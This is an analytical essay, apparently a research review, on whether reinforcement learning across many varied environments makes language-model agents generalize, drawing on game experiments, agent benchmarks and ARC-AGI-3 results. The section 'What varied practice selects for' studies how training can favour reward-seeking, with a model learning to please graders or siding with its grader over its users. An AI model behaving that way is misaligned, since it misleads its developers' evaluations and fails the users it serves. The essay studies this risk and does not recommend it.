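Two programs that behave alike at almost every step can still diverge over a long task. Suppose they respond differently to any given click only 1% of the time. Over 100 clicks, the chance that they diverge at least once can reach $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After that, the model may face a dialog box where the right move in one program is wrong in the other.

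The positive result deals with this case. Under Strong Proximity, the shared policy has to be nearly optimal from *every* state, including states that the model reaches only after a mistake:

$$\max_{\pi} V_M^{s}(\pi) - V_M^{s}(\pi^*) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } s$$

Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that provably generalizes if the environments also share deterministic transitions, even when the learner has to start each episode from the beginning. This fits Greenblatt's observation that persistence and recovery from mistakes seem to transfer. Undoing a bad edit and checking the result is a sensible response in almost any program.

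The impossibility result is about the worst case, and transfer between office programs may be much easier than in the examples mathematicians construct. A pre-trained language model also starts with a lot of knowledge that the theorem's learner lacks. Still, the result undermines the common inference that skills will transfer between two environments because they look alike.

All three studies draw their test environments from the same distribution as their training environments. They support expecting a model to do better in held-out environments of the kinds it practised in, but they give no reason to expect success in kinds of work that the developer's distribution leaves out. A developer could try to make the distribution broad enough to include nearly all real work. That plan is coherent, but achieving such breadth would be the hard part.

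### Steady gains without any transfer

A model can keep getting more useful as its developer adds kinds of task, even if its general skill isn't growing. An invented example shows why.

Suppose there are a million types of task, and that their popularity follows Zipf's law, a pattern found in word frequencies and city sizes. The second most common type comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The developer trains on the most common types first. The model does those perfectly and fails at everything else, so it has no transfer whatever. If it has trained on $n$ types, the share of users' requests that it can handle is

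$$S(n) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.577}{14.39}$$

where $r$ is a type's rank in popularity.

| Types trained on | Share of all types | Share of requests handled | Share if the model also does a fifth of untrained requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 68% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 84% | 87% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of task types adds 16 percentage points, so this model's usefulness would form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of that number. The line would resemble the curves Amodei described for performance against training time, although in this model the increase comes entirely from coverage.

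The model in the last column has some real transfer, so it handles a fifth of the requests it never trained for. It is more useful than the first model throughout, but its line is flatter, rising about 13 points for each tenfold increase instead of 16, because some of the new training covers requests it would have handled anyway. The slope is therefore a poor guide to how much a model generalizes. Testing on held-out types would show the difference clearly, because the first model would score zero and the second 20%.

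The example also shows why coverage is commercially attractive. A developer that trained on 1,000 types chosen at random would expect to handle 0.1% of requests, while one that trained on the 1,000 most popular types would handle about half. Real demand may not follow Zipf's law this closely, and real tasks overlap, so the exact percentages mean little.

### From platform games to simulated worlds

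Before anyone trained language models this way, researchers studied the question in games, because a program can generate unlimited new levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels.

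Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels overfitted badly, scoring much better on familiar levels than on new ones. Even agents trained on 16,000 levels still did better on familiar ones. Each agent had 256 million steps of practice, and an episode lasted about 100 steps, so an agent with 100 levels played each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each about 160 times. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels played around two million, each only once, and did best on new ones.

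The CoinRun result might have depended on particular features of that one game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun, and varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. Agents overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the *training* levels. The researchers suggested that a varied set acts as a curriculum, because an agent can learn on easy levels what it needs for the hard ones. If something similar happens with office tasks, variety could be worth adding for the gains on the training tasks alone, even if the skills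 don't transfer to unfamiliar programs.

But the researchers trained a separate agent for each game, so an agent that had learned one game from 10,000 levels had no practice at the other 15 and was not expected to play them. And by Zhang and colleagues' definition, all the levels of a game are one environment with many starting conditions.

DeepMind's XLand went further by varying both the worlds and the goals. An agent in XLand moves around a three-dimensional landscape of ramps and coloured objects, sometimes with other players, and has to achieve goals such as getting a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid or keeping an opponent in sight. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) reported that each agent in the final generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks and 200 billion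 steps. The agents earned some reward on nearly every held-out task that was humanly possible, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. On some difficult new tasks, they did well after about 30 minutes of further training, while agents that started from scratch learned nothing.

This is evidence for faster learning as well as better first attempts, though the further training changed the agents' weights. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) had to learn with its weights fixed. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agent Team (2023) added hidden rules to XLand that the agent had to discover by experiment. For instance, touching two particular objects together might turn them into a third. The agent got several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones. On hand-designed tasks it had never practised, AdA improved over a few tries about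 as quickly as human players did.

The team also compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion, and the larger pool produced better adaptation. Larger networks and longer memories helped too. The training selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, for much the same reason that developers now prefer tasks with a medium success rate. This experiment is the closest of those in games to what Greenblatt has in mind, because the rules differed from task to task and the agent became good at discovering them.

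What stayed the same is just as important for interpreting these results:

| Experiment | What varied in training | What was new in the test | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Layouts and obstacles | Layouts and obstacles | Rules, controls, goal, and a coin at the end of the level |
| Procgen | Levels of one game per agent | Levels of that game | The game itself |
| XLand | Landscapes, objects, goals and opponents | New combinations, some designed by hand | Physics, controls, viewpoint and the vocabulary of goals |
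| AdA | The same, plus hidden rules | New combinations and rules | Physics, controls, viewpoint and the form that a rule could take |

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the far end, then moved it for the test. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but often went straight past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so even many thousands of levels couldn't teach the agents which was the goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just a few percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Varying the feature that distinguishes the intended goal, even in a few levels, can therefore help more than adding many levels that vary only other features.

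### Since 2025

In *Kinetix*, a 2025 conference paper, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues widened the range of tasks further by training an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics problems with motors, thrusters and jointed shapes. The agent could solve some human-designed levels it had never practised, such as simple walking and grasping problems. Training it further on one of these levels worked much better than training a new agent from scratch, and sometimes succeeded where training from scratch failed. As in XLand, the human-designed levels used the same parts and physics as the generated ones.

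DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, follows instructions in commercial video games, and DeepMind tested it in games it hadn't trained on. The rules and controls of these games differ much more than the levels of CoinRun do. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a language model pre-trained on plenty of text about video games, so its success can't be attributed to practice in other games alone. The same problem affects most experiments that train language models on some environments and test them on others.

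Current language models may repeat each task about as often as a game-playing agent that overfitted. Lambert reports that Beam's reinforcement learning used more than 100 million rollouts. If those were spread across a million environments, his general figure for a large run, each environment would get about 100. That is close to the 160 plays per level for the CoinRun agent that still overfitted with 16,000 levels. The comparison is only suggestive, because developers keep some tasks longer than others and a language model, unlike the CoinRun agents, begins with useful habits. Still, a model might learn the quirks of particular environments even when it trains on a million of them.

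### What varied practice selects for

The argument so far suggests that variety favours behaviours that work across many environments. The examples have been useful ones, such as searching for a command or checking one's work, but variety could equally favour working out how the grader awards points.

A simple formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how such habits spread. Let $s$ be 1 if a rollout shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w$ be the factor by which training favours that rollout. Then the share of rollouts with the trait changes by

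$$\Delta\bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where the bars denote averages, and the covariance is positive when rollouts with the trait tend to be favoured. Suppose that a fifth of a model's rollouts include a check of the grader's likely criteria. These succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. If training kept only successes and reproduced them in proportion, then $\bar{w} = 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.44$ and the covariance is $0.12 - 0.44 \times 0.2 = 0.032$. The share with the trait would rise by $0.032/0.44$, about 7 points, to 27%. It would rise whether the check *caused* the extra successes or merely tended to accompany whatever did.

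*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models. The researchers gave each prompt-response pair a fixed trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with the quality that did. They varied how common the trait was at the start and how strong the correlation was. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation tracked these changes closely. When no response had the trait at the start, training could not produce it.

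Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework predicts that, with total compute fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

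The reason for holding compute fixed is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has a budget of $B$ units of practice to divide equally among $N$ environments, and that practice in one environment counts as a fraction $\tau$ of the same practice in another. The effective practice that a habit gets in each environment is

$$\frac{B}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\tau\big)$$

With a single environment, every habit gets all of $B$ as practice. With 100 environments, a local trick with $\tau = 0.01$ gets about 2% of $B$, while a general habit with $\tau = 0.5$ gets about 50%. The general habit therefore gets about 25 times as much practice as the local trick, although $B$ is unchanged. This is a good reason to expect variety to produce broadly useful skills, and an equally good reason to expect it to produce bad habits that are useful across many environments.

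An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* describes the competition in more detail. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it does the task by local habits. The model has a separate skill for each, which improves faster the more often the model uses it. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can come to dominate if it starts out more successful or if the model gets better at it quickly. Adding environments favors it further if it transfers well. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it takes before it dominates, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

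The toy model's conclusion depends on reasoning about reward being helpful on average and transferring at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also assumes that improving at a task by ordinary means doesn't help an AI that is reasoning about reward, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes widely without being a form of reward-seeking. Another argued that if reward-seeking depends on local skills anyway, an AI may do better to improve those skills and skip the extra reasoning. These objections don't undermine the case for general strategies, but they make it much less certain that training will favor reward-seeking over the others.

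Graders probably matter a lot here. If every grader checked the actual task perfectly and the instructions were complete, a model would gain little from thinking about the grader. Doing so helps most when instructions are vague or graders are easy to exploit, and a developer that builds environments quickly may get many of both. A reward-seeking model could also score very well in held-out environments, since those have graders too, and its developer might then mistake skill at pleasing graders for skill at the work. The difference may show up only when a customer uses the model without a grader, though *Physics of RL* notes that such a model might still behave well if it imagined what a good grader would reward.

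This selection matters more now that post-training takes about 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute, according to estimates Lambert cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR.

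Olmo 3 and o3 may have differed before reinforcement learning began. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are already common before reinforcement learning gain the most from it. On that view, pre-training and mid-training partly determine which general strategy later dominates, and two developers could get different results from the same environments. The two models also differ in size and in how much reinforcement learning they had. Neither study varied the number of environments while holding compute fixed, so neither tested the prediction about variety.

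## Experiments that train language models on some environments and test on others

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from experiments that train a language model in some environments and test it in others. Training usually helps a great deal with new tasks in a familiar environment, but it helps much less in an unfamiliar one and sometimes makes performance worse. Results conflict on whether adding more environments fixes this. Most of the experiments use open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, so their comparisons are more informative than their exact scores.

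### Training in one environment at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. In WebShop, the agent has to find a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game in the style of Minecraft, ALFWorld simulates household chores, and BabyAI gives the agent instructions to carry out in a small grid world. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. The 7B model scored as follows, out of 100:

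| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

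On average, a copy gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 points in the others, about a twelfth as much. For the 3B model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points. Across both model sizes, 28 of the 40 scores in the other environments went up.

By contrast, training transferred well to new tasks in the same environment. A 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the harder ones, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on the harder ones directly.

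The biggest gain in an environment the model hadn't trained on came from practice in SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. A plausible reason is that the trained model searched for the key details, a useful habit with any search engine, while the untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. Practice in ALFWorld didn't teach this habit. In a SearchQA attempt that the researchers examined, the ALFWorld-trained model repeated nearly the same search until it failed.

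Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. However, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the results. A model that starts at 15 may gain a lot just by learning to issue well-formed commands, and that gain could hide a loss in planning. One could test this by rewarding a model only for well-formed commands and then measuring its WebShop score.

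In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. The four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid without getting it stuck). Scores in the environments the model hadn't trained in mostly fell, including all twelve in the main comparison.

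In this study, practising either Sokoban or ALFWorld lowered the model's success rate on SciWorld tasks, from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban and to 10.0% after ALFWorld. The best-known result is that Sokoban puzzles led to better generalization in SciWorld than ALFWorld did, meaning a smaller drop in score, although ALFWorld's household chores look much more like SciWorld's laboratory work.

The two studies' results conflict even where they share environments. After practice in ALFWorld, Xi's 7B model gained 5.7 points in WebShop, while Liu's model lost 7.8. Liu and colleagues had already trained their model a little in WebShop, so it may have had specialized skill to lose. But one of Xi's models learned WebShop thoroughly, then practised TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. The groups also used different model families and training procedures, and any of these differences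 might explain the conflict.

### What the warm-up contributed

Mid-training complicates these comparisons, because it can supply a skill that an experimenter then credits to practice in environments. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem directly. Their Llama model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, and even long practice there didn't help. So they gave one version of the model a warm-up similar to mid-training. It imitated expert solutions from SciWorld, along with the model's own attempts from ALFWorld and WebShop. They then put versions with and without the warm-up through identical reinforcement learning:

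| Practised in | Tested in | Warm-up included the test environment? | Score without warm-up | Score with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The same practice in Sokoban lowered the model's WebShop score by more than half without the warm-up, but by only about a ninth with it. The warm-up protected skills in the environments it covered, even though its ALFWorld and WebShop examples still included failures. The model's skill at Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover, became more fragile.

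A developer could therefore see good scores in "held-out" environments after reinforcement learning mainly because mid-training had already covered them. Strictly speaking, WebShop and ALFWorld are not held out for the model that had the warm-up. The problem is worse for outsiders studying commercial models, who usually don't know what mid-training included.

It is harder to say which training stage contributes most. In SciWorld, success was 3.1% without the warm-up and 18.0% with it. Practising in SciWorld then added 20.2 points after 150 training steps and 41.8 after 240. That is more than the warm-up added, but practice couldn't have added any points without the warm-up. In environments where the model didn't practise, reinforcement learning mostly reduced its skill, so nearly all the skill it still had there came from earlier stages.

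### More environments or more problems

Training in many environments might transfer better than training in one. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. They kept 50 for testing and trained four small models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, with each collection containing the smaller ones. The training setup was otherwise the same.

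For all four models, every increase in the number of training environments raised accuracy in the held-out environments. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain this result. It is the clearest evidence so far that variety itself helps language models.

The training and test environments are similar, though. In all 400, the model reads a question and writes an answer, without acting and observing what happens, so under the definition used by Zhang and colleagues they are arguably 400 kinds of task in one environment. Many are also closely related. At least six are problems about spanning trees (ways to connect every point in a network without loops), and two are versions of a puzzle called Binario.

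If each held-out environment had exactly one close relative among the other 399, a collection of 16 would contain that relative about 4% of the time, and a collection of 256 about 64% of the time. Some of the rise could then occur because larger collections are more likely to include the relative. Repeating the experiment with the relatives removed would show how much.

Zeng and colleagues also tested models on problems from outside their own collection. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after heavy training on about 136,000 problems. Training it in all 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, using about 1,100 processor-hours. Continuing with the old problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 processor-hours. But the model had already exhausted those problems, so any fresh set might have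 produced a larger gain. For a fairer comparison, they took a model that had never had this kind of training and trained it on either the 400 environments or 103,000 new mathematics problems. Training on the environments led to an average score about two points higher, with most of the advantage on tests other than contest mathematics.

Another way to separate variety from quantity is to fix the number of problems and change how many kinds there are. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved hardly any more from 81,000 real programming problems than from 25,000. They then compared training on 20,000 synthetic problems from one environment with training on 5,000 from each of four. In the single environment, the model had to write a program from a description and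 some examples. In the other three, it had to work out a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or find an input that would make a test fail.

Spreading the problems over four environments instead of one raised scores in mathematics, which none of the environments taught directly. On new programming problems, the model did slightly worse with one attempt per problem but solved more with ten. This suggests variety helped the model keep a wider range of approaches, whereas training on one environment made its most common approach more reliable. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the four synthetic environments also produced higher mathematics scores than training it on 25,000 real contest problems.

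The comparison with real problems has a weakness, because a much larger model wrote the synthetic ones and the researchers filtered them by difficulty. The comparison of one environment with four avoids this but doesn't show which of the new environments caused the gain in mathematics. Predicting a program's output takes careful calculation, so those problems alone might have caused it. Sancaktar and colleagues could test this by training on 20,000 problems from each environment separately. If one environment did as well as the mixture, the gain would come from similarity to mathematics and would be little evidence that variety helps.

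Two studies of tool use come closer to office work. Both test on BFCL, which checks whether a model calls software functions correctly. In *ToolVerse* (2026), increasing the number of environments from 100 to 422 raised the BFCL score from 35.0% to 37.5%, and the score on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, from 27.3% to 32.4%. That is about two doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.2 points on BFCL and 2.4 on τ²-Bench. At that rate, going from 422 environments to a million would add about 13 points on BFCL. An extrapolation that long from so few points is unreliable, but it gives a sense of how gradual the improvement was.

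*EnvFactory* (2026) reports that three sizes of Qwen3 improved on BFCL's multi-step tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The researchers describe the smaller gain from the second increase as diminishing returns. But that increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the first, so its gain would be smaller even if every environment were equally useful. The models also imitated example solutions from each set of environments before reinforcement learning, so it is hard to attribute either gain to reinforcement learning alone.

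### When extra environments stop helping

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found no steady improvement. They collected 200 environments in which a model has to look at a picture, such as a maze, a chessboard or a sliding-block puzzle. Every training run used the same 7,680 problems' worth of practice, and performance went up and down as the number of environments grew. They tested the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL in 30 environments that they had kept out of all training:

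| Training environments | 4B, single answer | 4B, several steps | 8B, single answer | 8B, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30, sampled evenly by category | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30, selected by ability and conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Training on all 170 environments was no better overall than training on 30 ordinary ones, and clearly worse than training on 30 well-chosen ones. Part of the reason is that the budget was fixed, so each of the 170 environments supplied only about 45 problems, compared with 256 when there were 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been too little practice in some environments.

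A simple calculation shows why the number of environments might make little difference under a fixed budget. Suppose again that practice in one environment counts as a fraction $\tau$ of the same practice in another. If a developer divides $B$ units of practice among $N$ environments, a held-out environment gets the equivalent of

$$N \times \frac{B}{N} \times \tau = \tau B$$

$N$ cancels out, so more environments help with an unfamiliar one only if they raise $\tau$, for instance by making the model learn more general habits. By this reasoning, Zeng and colleagues saw improvement because going from one environment to 16 or 256 changed what their models learned, while the extra picture puzzles mostly repeated what models could already learn from 30.

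Adding environments can also lower $\tau$ if they interfere with each other. Let $g_i$ be the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve performance in environment $i$. Training in environment $j$ moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ along $g_j$ instead, which changes performance in environment $i$ by about

$$\Delta_i \approx \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

When the product is negative, training in one environment makes the model worse in the other. Zhu and colleagues measured these directions and used them to choose their 30 environments. They also had GPT-5 break down attempts in each environment into abilities, such as locating a target, and ended up with 72 core abilities. Their method adds one environment at a time, favouring those that require abilities not yet covered and avoiding those that resemble or conflict with environments already chosen. Without the check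 for conflict, nearly all the benefit disappeared, and the 4B model scored 18.5 on single answers and 6.8 on tasks with several steps.

Pictures seem to make the interference worse. Training one model on a mixture of environments, rather than a separate model on each, lowered the average score by 10.7% when the puzzles were shown as pictures and by 1.3% when the same puzzles were rewritten as text. Environments that present software as text may therefore interfere less with each other than ones that use screenshots.

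The experiment shows that a count of environments is a poor measure of how much variety a model gets. Frontier developers may still benefit from adding more environments, because they can increase the budget as they do so, and a larger model may have more room for skills that conflict in a small one.

### The same job through many harnesses

Unfamiliar environments usually come with unfamiliar tools and formats, so a model might score poorly in one only because it couldn't use the interface. Bai and colleagues isolated this effect by varying the harness while keeping the tasks and the environment fixed. They wrote three versions of each of the harness's five parts, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Some versions replaced the tools' names with meaningless ones and added tools that did nothing.

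For training, they chose 18 of these harnesses so that any two versions of different parts appeared together exactly twice. They tested the models under 18 other combinations and under Anthropic's Claude Code, which the models hadn't practised with. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got these scores on general computer tasks:

| Training | The usual harness | Unfamiliar combinations | Claude Code |
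|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Eighteen harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training under 18 harnesses barely reduced performance on the usual one and nearly eliminated the drop under unfamiliar combinations. It helped less with Claude Code, which differs from the training harnesses in ways that none of the 243 combinations cover. Behaviour improved most in keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors, skills that should also be useful outside these tests.

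Training with one harness could be worse than no training. On a harder set of professional tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 6.8% of the time under Claude Code before training, 5.8% after training with one harness and 14.8% after training with 18. So when a model trained in one environment does badly in another, it may have kept some of its new skill but have trouble using it through the new interface. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish this from a failure to learn anything general.

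As with the picture puzzles, training on a selection of 18 harnesses gave better results than training on all 243, even though the full set included the harnesses used in the test. The training budget was the same in both cases, so each harness got about 267 groups of attempts in the set of 18 and about 20 in the set of 243. The choice of harnesses also mattered. Under unfamiliar combinations, the 4B model scored 52.8 after training on the balanced set of 18 and 47.9 after training on 18 picked at random.

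### Number, realism and difficulty

Adding variety seems to help most at the start. Going from one harness to three gave the 4B model about three-quarters of the improvement it eventually got from 18. Zeng and colleagues found continued gains up to 256 environments, but beyond a few dozen the results depend heavily on which environments a developer adds and whether the budget grows with them. No experiment here comes near the million environments that Lambert attributes to a large run, so the effect of variety at that scale is unknown.

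The strongest case for realism comes from *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes a simulated customer-support organization with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The data supplier Surge AI built it, and experts wrote the grading criteria. After one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of new tasks in the same organization, up from 25.4%. Mehta (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 33.5% of tasks in *Corecraft* and GPT-5.1 High completed 36.9%.

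GLM 4.6 also improved on outside tests, by 7.4% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, 6.8% on the broader Tool Decathlon and 4.5% on part of BFCL. It is much larger than most of the other models discussed here, so these gains are useful evidence that transfer isn't limited to small models. They also show that training on a single detailed environment can improve performance elsewhere. However, retail customer service closely resembles customer support, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells environments like this one. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* attributes the gains to realism, expert grading and varied tasks, but separating their effects would require training on a cruder copy of the same organization with the same tasks.

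The evidence from puzzles suggests that training environments don't have to resemble real work. Zeng and colleagues improved programming and mathematics scores with environments they designed as exercises. Liu and colleagues proposed two properties to explain why training on Sokoban did less harm than training on ALFWorld: how much information the model has to read at each step and how much planning a task takes. Their Sokoban screens averaged 3,114 characters and their ALFWorld screens averaged 1,572. But they compared only four environments, so many other explanations would fit just as well.

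They then ran a better test, adding irrelevant text to the training environments, such as a remark that a wall is painted blue. For the model that had the warm-up, this raised the combined score in unpractised environments by 6% to 33%, depending on where it practised. Only one of the nine scores ended up higher than before any practice, so the extra text mostly reduced the damage from practice, perhaps because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered. Real offices are full of irrelevant information, so a tidy clone of a commercial program may look realistic but leave out clutter that could help training.

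The studies mostly agree that training tasks should be solvable but not easy. Sancaktar and colleagues trained copies of a model on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems. Easy problems brought quick gains, but medium problems led to better results on harder tests. The model learned slowly from hard problems because it rarely solved them. Zeng and colleagues made each environment harder whenever the model solved 90% of that environment's current hardest problems. Models trained this way did better in held-out environments than models trained on a fixed range of difficulty, even when that range included every level the adaptive training had reached.

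Zhu and colleagues first described each picture in words, then gradually removed the descriptions. With their 30 selected environments, this alone raised the 4B model's held-out score on multi-step tasks from 12.2 to 15.3. Gradually enlarging the puzzles as well raised it to 16.8. The order of environments can also matter. Xi and colleagues found that training in BabyAI before the more demanding SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

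GRPO learns only from tasks where a model's attempts get mixed results, so tasks better matched to the model's ability give it more useful practice for the same money. That could raise scores everywhere without changing the share of a skill that transfers, so these results don't necessarily mean that difficult tasks teach more general skills.

That share shrinks as the test tasks become less like the training tasks, regardless of the environments' number, realism or difficulty. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the 4B model trained on the selected environments gained 24.6 points on single-answer problems of the kinds it was trained on, 7.2 on other kinds, and an average of 0.7 on three general tests of image understanding. Millidge told Patel that reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice, and these experiments support that claim for tasks similar to the training ones. They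 can't rule out the lasting gap he also described between simulation and real work, because every test was a benchmark or another simulated environment.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether models learn each new skill faster than the last. Xi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained the same 7B model in one environment after another. A model that had already learned WebShop scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for one that started with TextCraft. The advantage in final score is small, but a model could have a much larger advantage in how many rollouts it needs to reach that score.

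## What frontier models do on tasks they were not trained for

Frontier models have practised in far more environments than the small models in these experiments, so if variety produces broad competence, they should show it most clearly. But developers keep their training environments secret, so when a model does well at an unusual task, outsiders rarely know whether it practised something similar. When it does badly, the cause may be the harness. Results are still better evidence on the few tasks where nobody could have trained a model on the answer than on tasks where a developer could easily have arranged nearly identical practice.

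### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four things a player has to do: explore to find out what each action does, build a model of the rules, work out from rare rewards what counts as winning, and plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games rely only on basic concepts, so knowing a lot about accounting or chess shouldn't help.

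ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had 458 people play the benchmark's games. Humans can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and a model that needs more loses points. momom2 objected in *momom2's Shortform* that this punishes slightly clumsy play so heavily that the test mostly measures whether a model matches good human players. momom2 roughly estimated that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

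When ARC-AGI-3 launched, frontier models scored under 1% on it. The blogger ddxgz reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Scores then rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in two reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably from an adapted setup.

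| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

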